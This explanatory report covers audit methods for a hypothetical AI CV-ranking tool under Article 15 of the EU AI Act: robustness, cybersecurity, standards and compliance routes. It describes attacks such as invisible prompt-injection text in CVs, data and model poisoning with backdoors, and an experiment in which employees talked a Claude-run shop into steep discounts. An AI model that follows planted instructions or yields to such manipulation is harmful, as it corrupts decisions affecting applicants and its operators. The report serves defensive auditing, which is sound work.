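Checking a system's identity is only useful if somebody has decided which differences matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors check more often the things that change faster. Auditors would review a company's management and security practices once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of live systems automatically. As with a penetration test report, a finding would lapse when one of its stated assumptions no longer holds, for example because the model version, the safety settings or the way users reach the model has changed.

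For the ranking tool, the following changes would make evidence lapse:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the language model | All tests of scores | Attack tests and random sampling |
| Retraining of the scoring network | All tests of scores, and the formal proof | The same, and the proof |
| New PDF parser | Tests that started from a PDF | Code review, hidden-text attacks and rescanned CVs |
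| New processor or number format | The formal proof, unless it allowed for rounding | The proof, and a comparison of scores |
| Many more phone photographs | The bound on the failure rate | Random sampling from current CVs |
| A new kind of attack | The result of the old attack tests | Attack tests that include the new method |

Nobody has agreed how much a system's behaviour can change before its certificate should lapse. A changed fingerprint is an easy trigger to automate, but correcting a spelling mistake in the code changes the fingerprint just as replacing the model does. This trigger also misses the changes in the last two rows of the table, because new applicants and new attacks don't alter any files. The company therefore has to monitor incoming CVs and published research on attacks as well as its own software.

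## What the law requires on robustness and cybersecurity

From 2 December 2027, the company that sells the ranking tool must comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The article contains no figures, such as a maximum failure rate for rescanned CVs or a number of attacks that the tool must withstand. Providers, which are the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, have to get such figures elsewhere. European standards are the main intended source, but the standards bodies have not finished the ones on robustness and cybersecurity.

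### The text of Article 15

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation changed when Article 15 applies and how some companies can show compliance, but it did not change the article's wording. The article has five paragraphs, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk AI systems so that they reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.

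Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It places no obligations on providers, but it suggests that legislators did not think the existing methods were good enough.

Under paragraph 3, providers must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. An employer who buys the ranking tool should therefore be able to find all of this in the instructions.

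Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy, such as a backup system. The paragraph also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. Suppose the ranking tool learned from recruiters' decisions, and recruiters mostly interviewed the applicants it ranked highly. Applicants it underrated would rarely get hired, and training on those decisions would reinforce its low scores.

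Under the cybersecurity requirements in paragraph 5, systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The paragraph then lists attacks specific to AI.

### How much resilience is enough

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare this wording with machine learning research. They first note that paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which seems to contradict paragraph 4's requirement of as much as possible. They read paragraph 1 as a general principle that paragraph 4 makes specific, so the appropriate level for errors and faults is the highest possible one.

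Articles 8 and 9 limit what "possible" requires. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 allows some risk to remain and lets providers balance one requirement against another. A provider will probably find it hardest to defend leaving out a measure that its competitors use at reasonable cost. The required level also rises as methods improve, so a system that was robust enough in 2027 may not be in 2030.

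For cybersecurity, the Act requires only that systems be "resilient" and that the technical solutions suit the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for attacks is slightly lower than the one for accidents, and suggest this is because providers have more control over their own errors than over attackers. They also read the text as accepting that complex models cannot resist every attack, which fits the poor record of published defences against adaptive attacks.

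This difference depends on a few words, and the limits in Articles 8 and 9 apply to both duties. No court has yet applied Article 15 to a high-risk system. An auditor would therefore be unwise to set a lower pass mark for attacks because of this difference alone.

The word "consistently" is also undefined. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure changes in performance over time by the variance of a metric. Suppose one tool fails on 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 of every 1,000 rescanned CVs in three successive months, and another on 0.1, 0.1 and 2.5. Both average 0.9, but the first is more consistent. A company would need thousands of test CVs a month to tell such small differences from chance. Low variance is also not enough by itself, because a tool that fails on exactly 5% of CVs every month has zero variance.

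"Lifecycle" might mean only the time a system is in use, or everything from design to retirement. Article 2 exempts systems from the Act during development and testing, except when they are tested in real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues therefore suggest that "lifecycle" may oblige providers to consider robustness from the design stage, even though the system does not have to meet the requirement yet.

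Two further ambiguities affect an auditor's measurements. Article 15 applies to systems, while most research concerns models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then combine the results, but nobody has specified how. The Act also lets the provider choose the accuracy metric. Since researchers often report robustness as a drop in accuracy, a provider could pick the metric that drops least, which Nolte and colleagues call "robustness hacking".

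### Accidents under robustness, attacks under cybersecurity

Paragraph 4 of the Act covers robustness, which concerns unintended failures, and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, which concerns failures caused deliberately. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both. According to Nolte and colleagues, non-adversarial robustness corresponds roughly to paragraph 4 and adversarial robustness to paragraph 5.

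EU documents used to treat resilience to attack as part of robustness, as researchers do. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the EU's expert group put it under "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 Commission white paper listed it under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved it to cybersecurity. One recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, still describes resistance to manipulation as part of technical robustness.

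The split also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts accidental threats as cybersecurity threats. The AI Act relies on certificates issued under that law, so "cybersecurity" has a broader meaning in the certificate than in the requirement it is supposed to satisfy.

In a contract, a supplier's promise of "robustness within the meaning of Article 15(4)" does not cover attacks. Test results that a laboratory reports as "adversarial robustness" belong in the company's cybersecurity file.

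### Dirt, stickers and hidden text

Whether a failure falls under paragraph 4 or paragraph 5 can depend on a person's intent, which a system's input does not show. Suppose an AI system uses pictures from a camera to detect stopped vehicles and close a road tunnel. If mud on the lens hides a stopped lorry, paragraph 4 applies. If somebody puts a sticker on the same part of the lens to blind the system, paragraph 5 applies. If a child put the sticker there for fun, with no thought of the system, the failure falls under paragraph 4 again. The pictures may be identical in all three cases, and an alarm for blocked lenses would deal with them all.

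The split is more useful as a guide to testing, because auditors should sample positions at random to test for mud, but search for the worst position to test for a deliberately placed sticker. If the search finds a dangerous position, it also reveals an accident risk, since mud could land there too.

Paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised third parties", so on a narrow reading it does not apply to an applicant who hides instructions in a CV, because the company invited the applicant to upload a file. A broader reading, on which permission to apply for a job does not include permission to interfere with the scoring, seems better. The paragraph names adversarial examples, and these often arrive through an input that outsiders may legitimately use.

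The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026), supports this reading. It defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in which someone embeds instructions in data, such as a document, that the system later processes. A CV with hidden instructions fits this definition. But some applicants hide only a list of skills, and others may use a template from the internet without knowing that it contains white text.

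The draft defines an adversarial example as any input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This does not follow the Act's split, because the definition does not mention intent, though a note connects such inputs with attacks. Read literally, the definition includes a speck of mud but may exclude 200 hidden words as too large a change. The hidden words could still count as "model evasion", which the draft defines without a size limit.

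The wording also doesn't clearly cover insiders, because a dishonest employee who alters the tool's training data is arguably not a third party. But paragraph 5 lists data poisoning without specifying who does it, so a cautious provider would include employees in its threat model.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to separate faults from attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it did not detect that they were exploiting its pricing. They were legitimate customers making requests, so the failure is hard to classify as either a fault or an attack. A shop agent like this is unlikely to be a high-risk system, but a hospital's purchasing agent could fail in the same way. The paper argues that accuracy,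 consistency and robustness are poor measures of an agent's performance, though robustness comes closest.

### The attacks that Article 15 lists

For vulnerabilities specific to AI, paragraph 5 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following:

| Term in the Act | Meaning | Example in the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data | Fake past applications |
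| Model poisoning | Manipulation of pre-trained components | A backdoor in the downloaded language model |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Invisible text in a CV |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extraction of information about the data or the model | Finding out from scores who applied |
| Model flaws | Undefined | Unclear |

A provider has to take suitable measures, but it does not have to prove that its model contains no backdoor, which would be impossible for the ranking tool. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to argue about which measures are suitable.

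"Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the other items on the list exploit models that work as designed. Nolte and colleagues propose reading the term as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading fits the context but adds little to the rest of the list.

They also propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when a non-AI model, such as a set of rules written by people, replaced the AI model. One difficulty is that this test can classify two hidden-text attacks differently even though the same filter would stop both. A rule-based program that counts keywords would ignore a hidden instruction to rank the applicant first, so that vulnerability is specific to AI. But a hidden list of skills would fool the keyword counter as well, so that vulnerability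 is not. The result also depends on which set of rules one imagines.

The Act requires organisational measures, such as staff procedures, as well as technical ones for robustness, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks. The draft standard covers both kinds of measures.

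Providers often cannot deal with model poisoning on their own, because they did not train the model. Article 25 therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), make breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The hiring company's downloaded language model might or might not count as one, but a legal right to information is of limited use either way if the people who posted the model are strangers who kept no records.

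### When Article 15 applies

High-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Recitals in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities to supervise the rules. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring.
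- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the hiring company sells version 2.3 before December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting Article 15. According to the recitals, new copies of the same type and model are exempt too. The amended text does not define a significant change, so the company and its regulator may disagree about whether fine-tuning the language model is one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

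For some products, Article 15 may never apply in full. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it can limit Articles 9 to 15 because another product law already gives at least equal protection. Most of the Act does not apply directly to machinery, because machinery has moved to a different part of Annex I. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

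### Three ways to show compliance

A provider can use its own evidence in the technical documentation to show that a system complies with Article 15, but three other routes offer more legal certainty.

**Harmonised standards.** If a system follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Using a standard is voluntary, but manufacturers of some products may skip an outside assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, for all the Act's requirements on high-risk systems. If a standard is missing, these manufacturers may therefore have to pay for an outside assessor. The hiring company will assess its own tool, because among the Annex III uses only biometric systems can need an outside assessor.

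The **Cyber Resilience Act** of 2024 sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets those requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendments repeat this rule in Article 42 of the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product complies with the law, covers the requirements of Article 15. A declaration that covers passwords and software updates but omits data poisoning does not establish compliance on data poisoning. The rule also does not cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. The ranking tool may not qualify, since the Cyber Resilience Act generally concerns products that a company places on the market, and customers use this tool only through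 a website.

**Cybersecurity certificates.** A certificate or statement of conformity under the Cybersecurity Act also creates a presumption that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as it covers them. An auditor should check which components and attacks the assessors examined, because a certificate for the server a model runs on is not evidence about hidden text.

For the tunnel camera, a perfect declaration or certificate under the last two routes could satisfy the provider's duty regarding the sticker, but the provider would still have to show that the system can handle mud.

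### The state of the standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The table shows the status of the standards most relevant to Article 15, based on the latest available records.

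| Document | Subject | Status | Presumption of compliance with Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI providers | Published as a harmonised standard in October 2026 | None, because it concerns a different article |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft, open for comment from May 2026 | None yet |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Separate project since August 2026 | None yet |
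| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI | Published in December 2025 | None |

The "pr" marks a draft. National standards bodies comment on it during the enquiry stage, and the committee then revises it. Providers can rely on the presumption only after the final text is published and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The enquiry stage for prEN 18282 began on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. If that date holds, providers will have less than eleven months to apply the standard before December 2027.

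The draft sets out how to identify threats and weaknesses, choose measures, test them and document the results. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. It lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if the provider justifies this in its documentation. The draft also states that no set of measures can guarantee protection against all attacks, so a company that follows the finished standard could be legally presumed to comply and still be successfully attacked.

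The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, which CEN-CENELEC leave to existing standards for computer systems. It would therefore not cover the Paradox.ai login with the password "123456", although that login plainly gave outsiders a way to exploit a system vulnerability, which paragraph 5 covers. A provider needs other evidence for that part of the duty. The Cyber Resilience Act could supply some of it for products within its scope, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first supporting standard on 18 November 2026.

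The robustness standard is further behind than the cybersecurity one. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project's start date as 4 August 2026 in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, sixteen months before Article 15 starts to apply to hiring tools. The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry three years after the Commission's request. Some earlier work on robustness probably carries over, but companies should plan for the possibility that no cited standard will exist in time.

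The committees also follow the legal split, with one working group responsible for the robustness project and another for cybersecurity. Tests for mud on the camera may therefore use different methods and thresholds from tests for a sticker on it.

The standards process has critics outside the committees too. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

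ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has already published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its 13 principles cover a system from design to the disposal of its data and model. Unlike prEN 18282, the standard includes the surrounding infrastructure and the supply chain. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. The standard does not cover accidental failures in the sense of paragraph 4. Because the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act, following it creates no presumption of conformity. An auditor can still use it as a checklist while the other standards remain unfinished, and as evidence of what the industry regarded as good practice in 2025.

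### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These rules have applied since August 2025.

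The argument that "adequate" means less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15 looks weak. Nolte and colleagues note that English dictionaries support a difference, but that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions, which have equal legal force, use the same word in both places.

The recital that explains Article 55 lists accidental model leaks as a threat, along with theft and the circumvention of safety measures. Cybersecurity therefore includes at least one kind of accident here, which does not fit the division in Article 15.

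Article 55 has no counterpart to the robustness duty, so developers of the largest models have no explicit duty to make them cope with noisy inputs or changed conditions. If the hiring company built its tool on such a model, it alone would have the duty to make the tool work on badly scanned CVs.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive cybersecurity measures and precautions against misuse, a subject the Act itself hardly addresses. Developers who sign the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers, including insiders, their protections should withstand, which is part of a threat model. The European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and the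 recitals of the 2026 amendments confirm that codes do not, although the Commission presents the code as comparable to such a standard. A developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but has less legal protection than a harmonised standard would give if an authority disagrees.

The amendments strengthen the Commission's AI Office, which directly supervises some AI systems. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into very large online platforms. The Future of Life Institute text allows the office to order access to a system, inspect company premises and appoint independent auditors. These powers could solve some of auditors' access problems, but auditors would still need evidence that the model a company provides is the one it actually uses.

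### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines robust and secure systems, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives auditors common terms. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a pass mark. ETSI lists versions of both among the references for its standard, so an auditor who works in the United States and Europe will meet many of the same terms.

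Some states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, also requires large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Because these laws concern disasters and the companies that build the largest models, neither would require the hiring company to test its tool with hidden text or rescanned CVs.

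AI companies have also made voluntary promises to the federal government. In July 2023, for example, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would carry out internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. The commitments set no pass mark for the testing.

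## Matching legal requirements to audit evidence

Before an audit under Article 15, the company selling the ranking tool has to restate each of the article's requirements as a claim that an auditor could disprove. The table gives an example for each of ten requirements. "Confirmed" means that a review, a proof or a complete test covers every case in the claim. "Bounded" means that the failure rate is below a stated limit, with a stated confidence. "Not refuted" means only that competent attackers tried and failed.

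| Demand | Checkable claim | Method | Strength of the evidence | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and faults | Rescanning or reformatting a CV moves its score by more than 5 points in at most 1 case in 1,000 | Random sampling | Bounded | Kinds of file that are rare in the sample |
| Redundancy | If a component fails, the tool withholds the score and a recruiter reads the CV | Fault injection and code review | Confirmed for the faults tried | Other faults, and faults that the main component and its backup share |
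| Feedback loops | No decision that a recruiter made after seeing a score enters the training data | Review of the training pipeline and its records | Confirmed, if the records are complete | Indirect loops, such as applicants who copy successful CVs |
| Unauthorised alteration | No outsider can change scores or model files through the web application | Penetration test and code review | Confirmed where every request passes one check, otherwise not refuted | Stolen passwords and more capable attackers |
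| Data poisoning | Every fine-tuning record comes from a real upload | Tracing of randomly chosen records | Bounded | Poison inside real uploads |
| Model poisoning | The language model is the file its publisher signed, and it has no backdoor | Signature check and trigger scan | Signature confirmed, backdoor claim at best not refuted | Triggers that the scanner does not look for |
| Adversarial examples | For 99% of applications, 200 invisible words cannot move the score by more than 5 points | Adaptive attack | Refuted or not refuted | Better attacks |
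| Confidentiality attacks | Fine-tuning is differentially private with a stated ε and δ | Proof, code review and canaries | Confirmed, if the code matches the proof | The language model's original training data, and copying of the tool |
| Model flaws | No single added word moves a score by more than 5 points | Complete test on 1,000 CVs | Confirmed for those CVs | Combinations of words, and flaws nobody listed |
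| Consistency over the lifecycle | The claim about rescanned CVs holds in every quarter | Repeated sampling and file fingerprints | Bounded for each quarter | Changes between tests |

A bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the auditor traces 200 of 50,000 fine-tuning records and finds a real upload behind each one. At 95% confidence, up to 1.5% of the records, or about 740, could still be fake. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to install a backdoor. If 250 of the records were fake, a sample of 200 would contain none of them 37% of the time. Tracing 600 records lowers this risk to 5%.

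### Redundancy

Paragraph 4 allows providers to use redundancy, which means having a second way to do a job if the first fails, but doesn't require it. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and leaves out sentences with "may", because they give permission and impose no duty. By that rule, a provider without a backup can comply if its system is resilient in some other way.

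A backup keeps the service running, while a fail-safe plan puts the system into a harmless state. For a hiring tool, the harmless state is not obvious. If the tool gives an unreadable CV a score of 0, the applicant goes to the bottom of the list, which is little better than a rejection. Leaving the score blank and listing the application separately for a recruiter to read is safer.

Many backups protect only against the loss of a machine. A non-binding guideline on robustness from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), illustrates redundancy with a system that helps the police recognise false crime reports. The system runs in several data centres, so a breakdown in one does not stop the service. But if all of them run the same model, they will misjudge the same reports.

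To protect against misread CVs, the company needs a backup that makes different mistakes. Suppose it adds a second parser from another maker, and each parser misreads 1 CV in 1,000. If their failures were unrelated, both would misread the same CV only once in a million. In practice, both will probably struggle with the same difficult files. Let p be the failure rate of each parser and β the share of failures with a common cause. Then

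P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 10%, both parsers fail on about 1 CV in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Confirming a rate of one in a million by random sampling would take about three million CVs. It takes much less work to collect 200 CVs that the first parser misreads and run the second parser on them. If the second parser misreads 20 of them, β is below about 14% at 95% confidence.

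An auditor can test the switch to a backup by causing faults on purpose. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists this method, called chaos engineering, among ways to verify the Act's requirements. For the ranking tool, the auditor could stop the parser halfway through a file, fill the disk, or make the language model return nothing, and then check whether the CV reaches a recruiter. The test should also include many failures at once, since a recruiter who suddenly receives 5,000 unscored CVs may not read them.

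Buscemi and colleagues apply their list to a system that looks for cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network, which the vehicle maker Scania is testing. They plan for the system to fall back on simpler rules or human monitoring if the model fails or its confidence drops. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, so they also check its calibration, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Even if the model is well calibrated on ordinary data, attackers can search for inputs that it gets wrong with high confidence.

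### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, the ranking tool's scores influence recruiters' decisions, and the company later trains the tool on those decisions, so the tool partly learns from its own scores.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let gₜ be the average difference in score between two groups of equally qualified applicants after t rounds of retraining. Each round passes on a share r of the old gap through recruiters' decisions, and adds d points from other causes:

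gₜ₊₁ = r × gₜ + d

Each round multiplies the existing gap by r and then adds d points. If there is no gap at first, d is 1 and r is 0.8, the gap is 1 point after the first round and 1.8 after the second, and it eventually settles at d/(1 − r), or 5 points. A test after the first round would therefore miss most of the eventual gap. If r is 1 or more, the gap keeps growing until something outside the model stops it.

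AESIA mostly recommends monitoring for drift and retraining the model. But in a feedback loop, recruiters follow the model's scores and their decisions increasingly match them, so a monitor that compares the two may not raise an alert. Retraining on those decisions then carries the gap into the next version.

AESIA's police example could contain such a loop. When officers find that the system has mislabelled a report, they record the correct label, and the developer uses these corrections in later training. But if the system labels a true report as false and nobody investigates it, the mistake won't be discovered. Investigating a random sample of the reports labelled false would help find these mistakes.

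The guideline is more useful on scope. The Act's duty covers systems that "continue to learn" after sale, which could be read to exclude a frozen model that the company replaces every six months. AESIA recommends the same precautions for systems that providers retrain and update, since a feedback loop can work just as well through a new version.

The company can break the direct loop by excluding every decision that a recruiter made after seeing a score. A reviewer can confirm this from the training code and the records, but the exclusion may leave too little training data. Alternatively, the company can measure the loop by hiding the scores from recruiters for a random 5% of applications. It then trains one copy of the scoring network on those decisions and another on an equal number of decisions made with scores visible, and the auditor compares the gap between groups in the two copies.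 Because the applications are chosen at random, the comparison is good evidence about one round of retraining. Longer loops, such as those created when applicants imitate the CVs of people who got hired, take years to observe.

### Model flaws

The Act does not define "model flaws". CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has a subsection on them, with headings on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. A claim that a model has no flaws is as hard to check as a claim that it has no backdoor. Nobody can list everything that might count, so an auditor can check only for specific flaws.

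The literature review by Owotogbe and colleagues suggests some possible flaws. A model may have learned a shortcut, such as a word that happened to be common among successful applicants. It may also have memorised its training examples, or depend on features that change easily. Since paragraph 5 concerns attacks, the auditor should also check whether anybody could exploit the flaw. For example, any applicant who hears that a tool adds 30 points for the word "Heidelberg" can exploit that flaw, whereas a tool that underrates nurses is merely inaccurate.

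An auditor can test every possible one-word addition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, adding each word to the end of 1,000 CVs takes 50 million scores, or about 14 hours at 1,000 scores a second. If no word moves any score by more than 5 points, the test confirms the claim for these CVs and this position in the text. Testing all pairs of words at the same speed would take about a month for a single CV, so for longer additions the auditor has to search for bad cases and can no longer rule them out.

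If the test finds "Heidelberg", the company can delete place names before scoring, and a reviewer can confirm this from the code. The auditor should then repeat the test, because the model may have learned the same shortcut from the name of the local university.

### How three other documents match methods to Article 15

Buscemi and colleagues list seven methods for Article 15. Five are tests: stress testing, drift detection, chaos engineering, red teaming and calibration. The other two are checks that a spare component exists and that a human can take over. All attacks fall under red teaming, but red teamers cannot establish where training records came from or whether a privacy proof matches its code. Tracking the origin of data appears in the full mapping under data governance, so an assessor who reads only the Article 15 part would miss it. None of the seven methods addresses feedback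 loops.

Clause 11 of prEN 18282 divides attacks more finely, with headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality, exploitation and red-team tests. It also has headings for the attacker's assumed knowledge and for the events in a system's life that trigger a test, both of which affect what a result means. Poisoning tests have a single heading, although the hiring company has records for its own applications and none for the language model's training data. The clause ends with less than a page of acceptance criteria, which leaves little room for a figure for each kind of attack. The draft supports only paragraph 5, so it does not cover errors, redundancy or feedback loops.

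AESIA's guideline covers those three and leaves most attacks to a separate guide. In one of its tests, the provider randomly changes 5% of the words in a crime report and checks whether the classification stays the same. This gives some evidence about accidental variation, but changing a random word can change the report's meaning, and a different classification may then be correct. For certifying robustness, AESIA suggests considering, among other things, software licences with ethical conditions. These licences restrict how people may use a system but provide no evidence about how it behaves.

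### From a measurement to "appropriate"

An auditor can show that at most 1 in 1,000 rescanned CVs gets a substantially different score, but somebody has to choose the threshold for an "appropriate" level of robustness.

For now, providers mostly set their own thresholds. In the AESIA guideline's example of a system that evaluates employees for promotion, the provider's design team chooses them. The guideline also lets developers wait until development to settle some values, whereas the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires the threshold before the assessment starts. Under the AESIA guideline, the provider has to document the chosen values as guaranteed minimums, and if the system can no longer meet them, it must be possible to alert a human operator or shut the system down.

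The choice of a threshold is partly a matter of measurement. Suppose N rescanned or reformatted CVs reach the tool each year, a share h of the failures costs the applicant an interview, and the company considers at most H lost interviews a year acceptable. The failure rate p then has to satisfy

p ≤ H / (N × h)

If N is 400,000, h is 10% and H is 40, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. The auditor can count N, measure p by sampling, and estimate h by ranking the same applicants with and without the altered scores. H is a decision about how many people may lose an interview because of a bad scan, so no test can measure it.

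This decision is still necessary even though Article 8 refers to the state of the art. Under that standard, the company can hardly defend a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, whatever H it prefers, if tests show that a rival tool at the same price fails on 1 in 5,000 of the same CVs. But such tests only rank the available tools, and the best one may still be too unreliable for hiring.

The company benefits from a high H, because applicants are the ones harmed by failures. An audit report should therefore state who chose each threshold, when, and why. Auditors can then test whether the system meets the threshold, and a regulator or court can decide whether the threshold was acceptable.

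### General standards or standards for each sector

Standards could take part of this choice away from providers, but people disagree about how specific they should be. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard cannot specify the right tests, because these depend on the system's use, data and model. They compare two systems that use the same broad type of neural network to look for disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, and the tuberculosis system with X-rays from another country.

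Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards to define terms and principles, sector standards to list the input changes that matter in each field, and a repository of recommended methods. Providers could propose additions to the repository between official updates.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general standards, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain, which is a serious advantage because the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines. But they consider it hardly feasible for general standards to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses, as the centre also wants. They add that the Commission's request to the standards bodies calls for specifications for particular uses where relevant. They also argue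 that sector standards need not fragment the rules if they share a common core.

The medical example supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Both systems are in the same sector, so one medical imaging standard would probably cover them. The kidney system's training and test images also came from different sources, and an attacker could alter an X-ray too. A sector standard would have to require both kinds of test or leave the choice to the provider, as a general standard does.

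A general standard could remove much of the vagueness by requiring every provider to state the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the criterion. Sector standards would be most useful for the conditions and thresholds that similar products share. For example, nearly every hiring tool must handle crooked scans, phone photographs and hidden text, and vendors have little reason to set their own limits on how many applicants may lose an interview as a result.

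### Who performs the assessment

The Act provides two routes for conformity assessment. Under the first, internal control, providers assess their own systems. Under the second, a notified body examines the provider's quality management and documentation. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has approved for this work.

The hiring company uses internal control, as do most other providers of Annex III systems. Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by the law covering that product, which often involves a notified body.

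Self-assessment is easier in practice because the company already has the weights, the data and the staff who built the system, while an outsider has to negotiate for access. But the same company writes the claim, chooses the threshold, runs the test and signs the declaration. Authorities can check the file later. The company can also hire an independent auditor, whose opinion adds evidence but doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

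A complete file may contain little evidence about robustness. Schnitzer and colleagues had four people with AI backgrounds classify the 87 requirements, and found that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. Most require the provider to organise a process or produce a document, so an assessor could mark most of them as met without running the model.

### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

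Owotogbe and colleagues studied what a robustness audit should include. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements, such as defining the scope of the claim and recording the limits of the evidence. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. About 81% of the ratings indicated agreement, and every requirement had at least 71% support. Based on respondents' comments, they added a 44th requirement, which nobody rated, that auditors identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

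The survey measured agreement, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits. An audit that meets all 44 might find no more failures than one that meets 20. Some of the statements are also hard to disagree with, such as that auditors should check data quality, which 87.5% supported. Independent review, which costs companies money and reduces their control, had less support. Of the 128 respondents, 97 agreed with it, and two fewer would have put it below the study's 75% mark for strong support.

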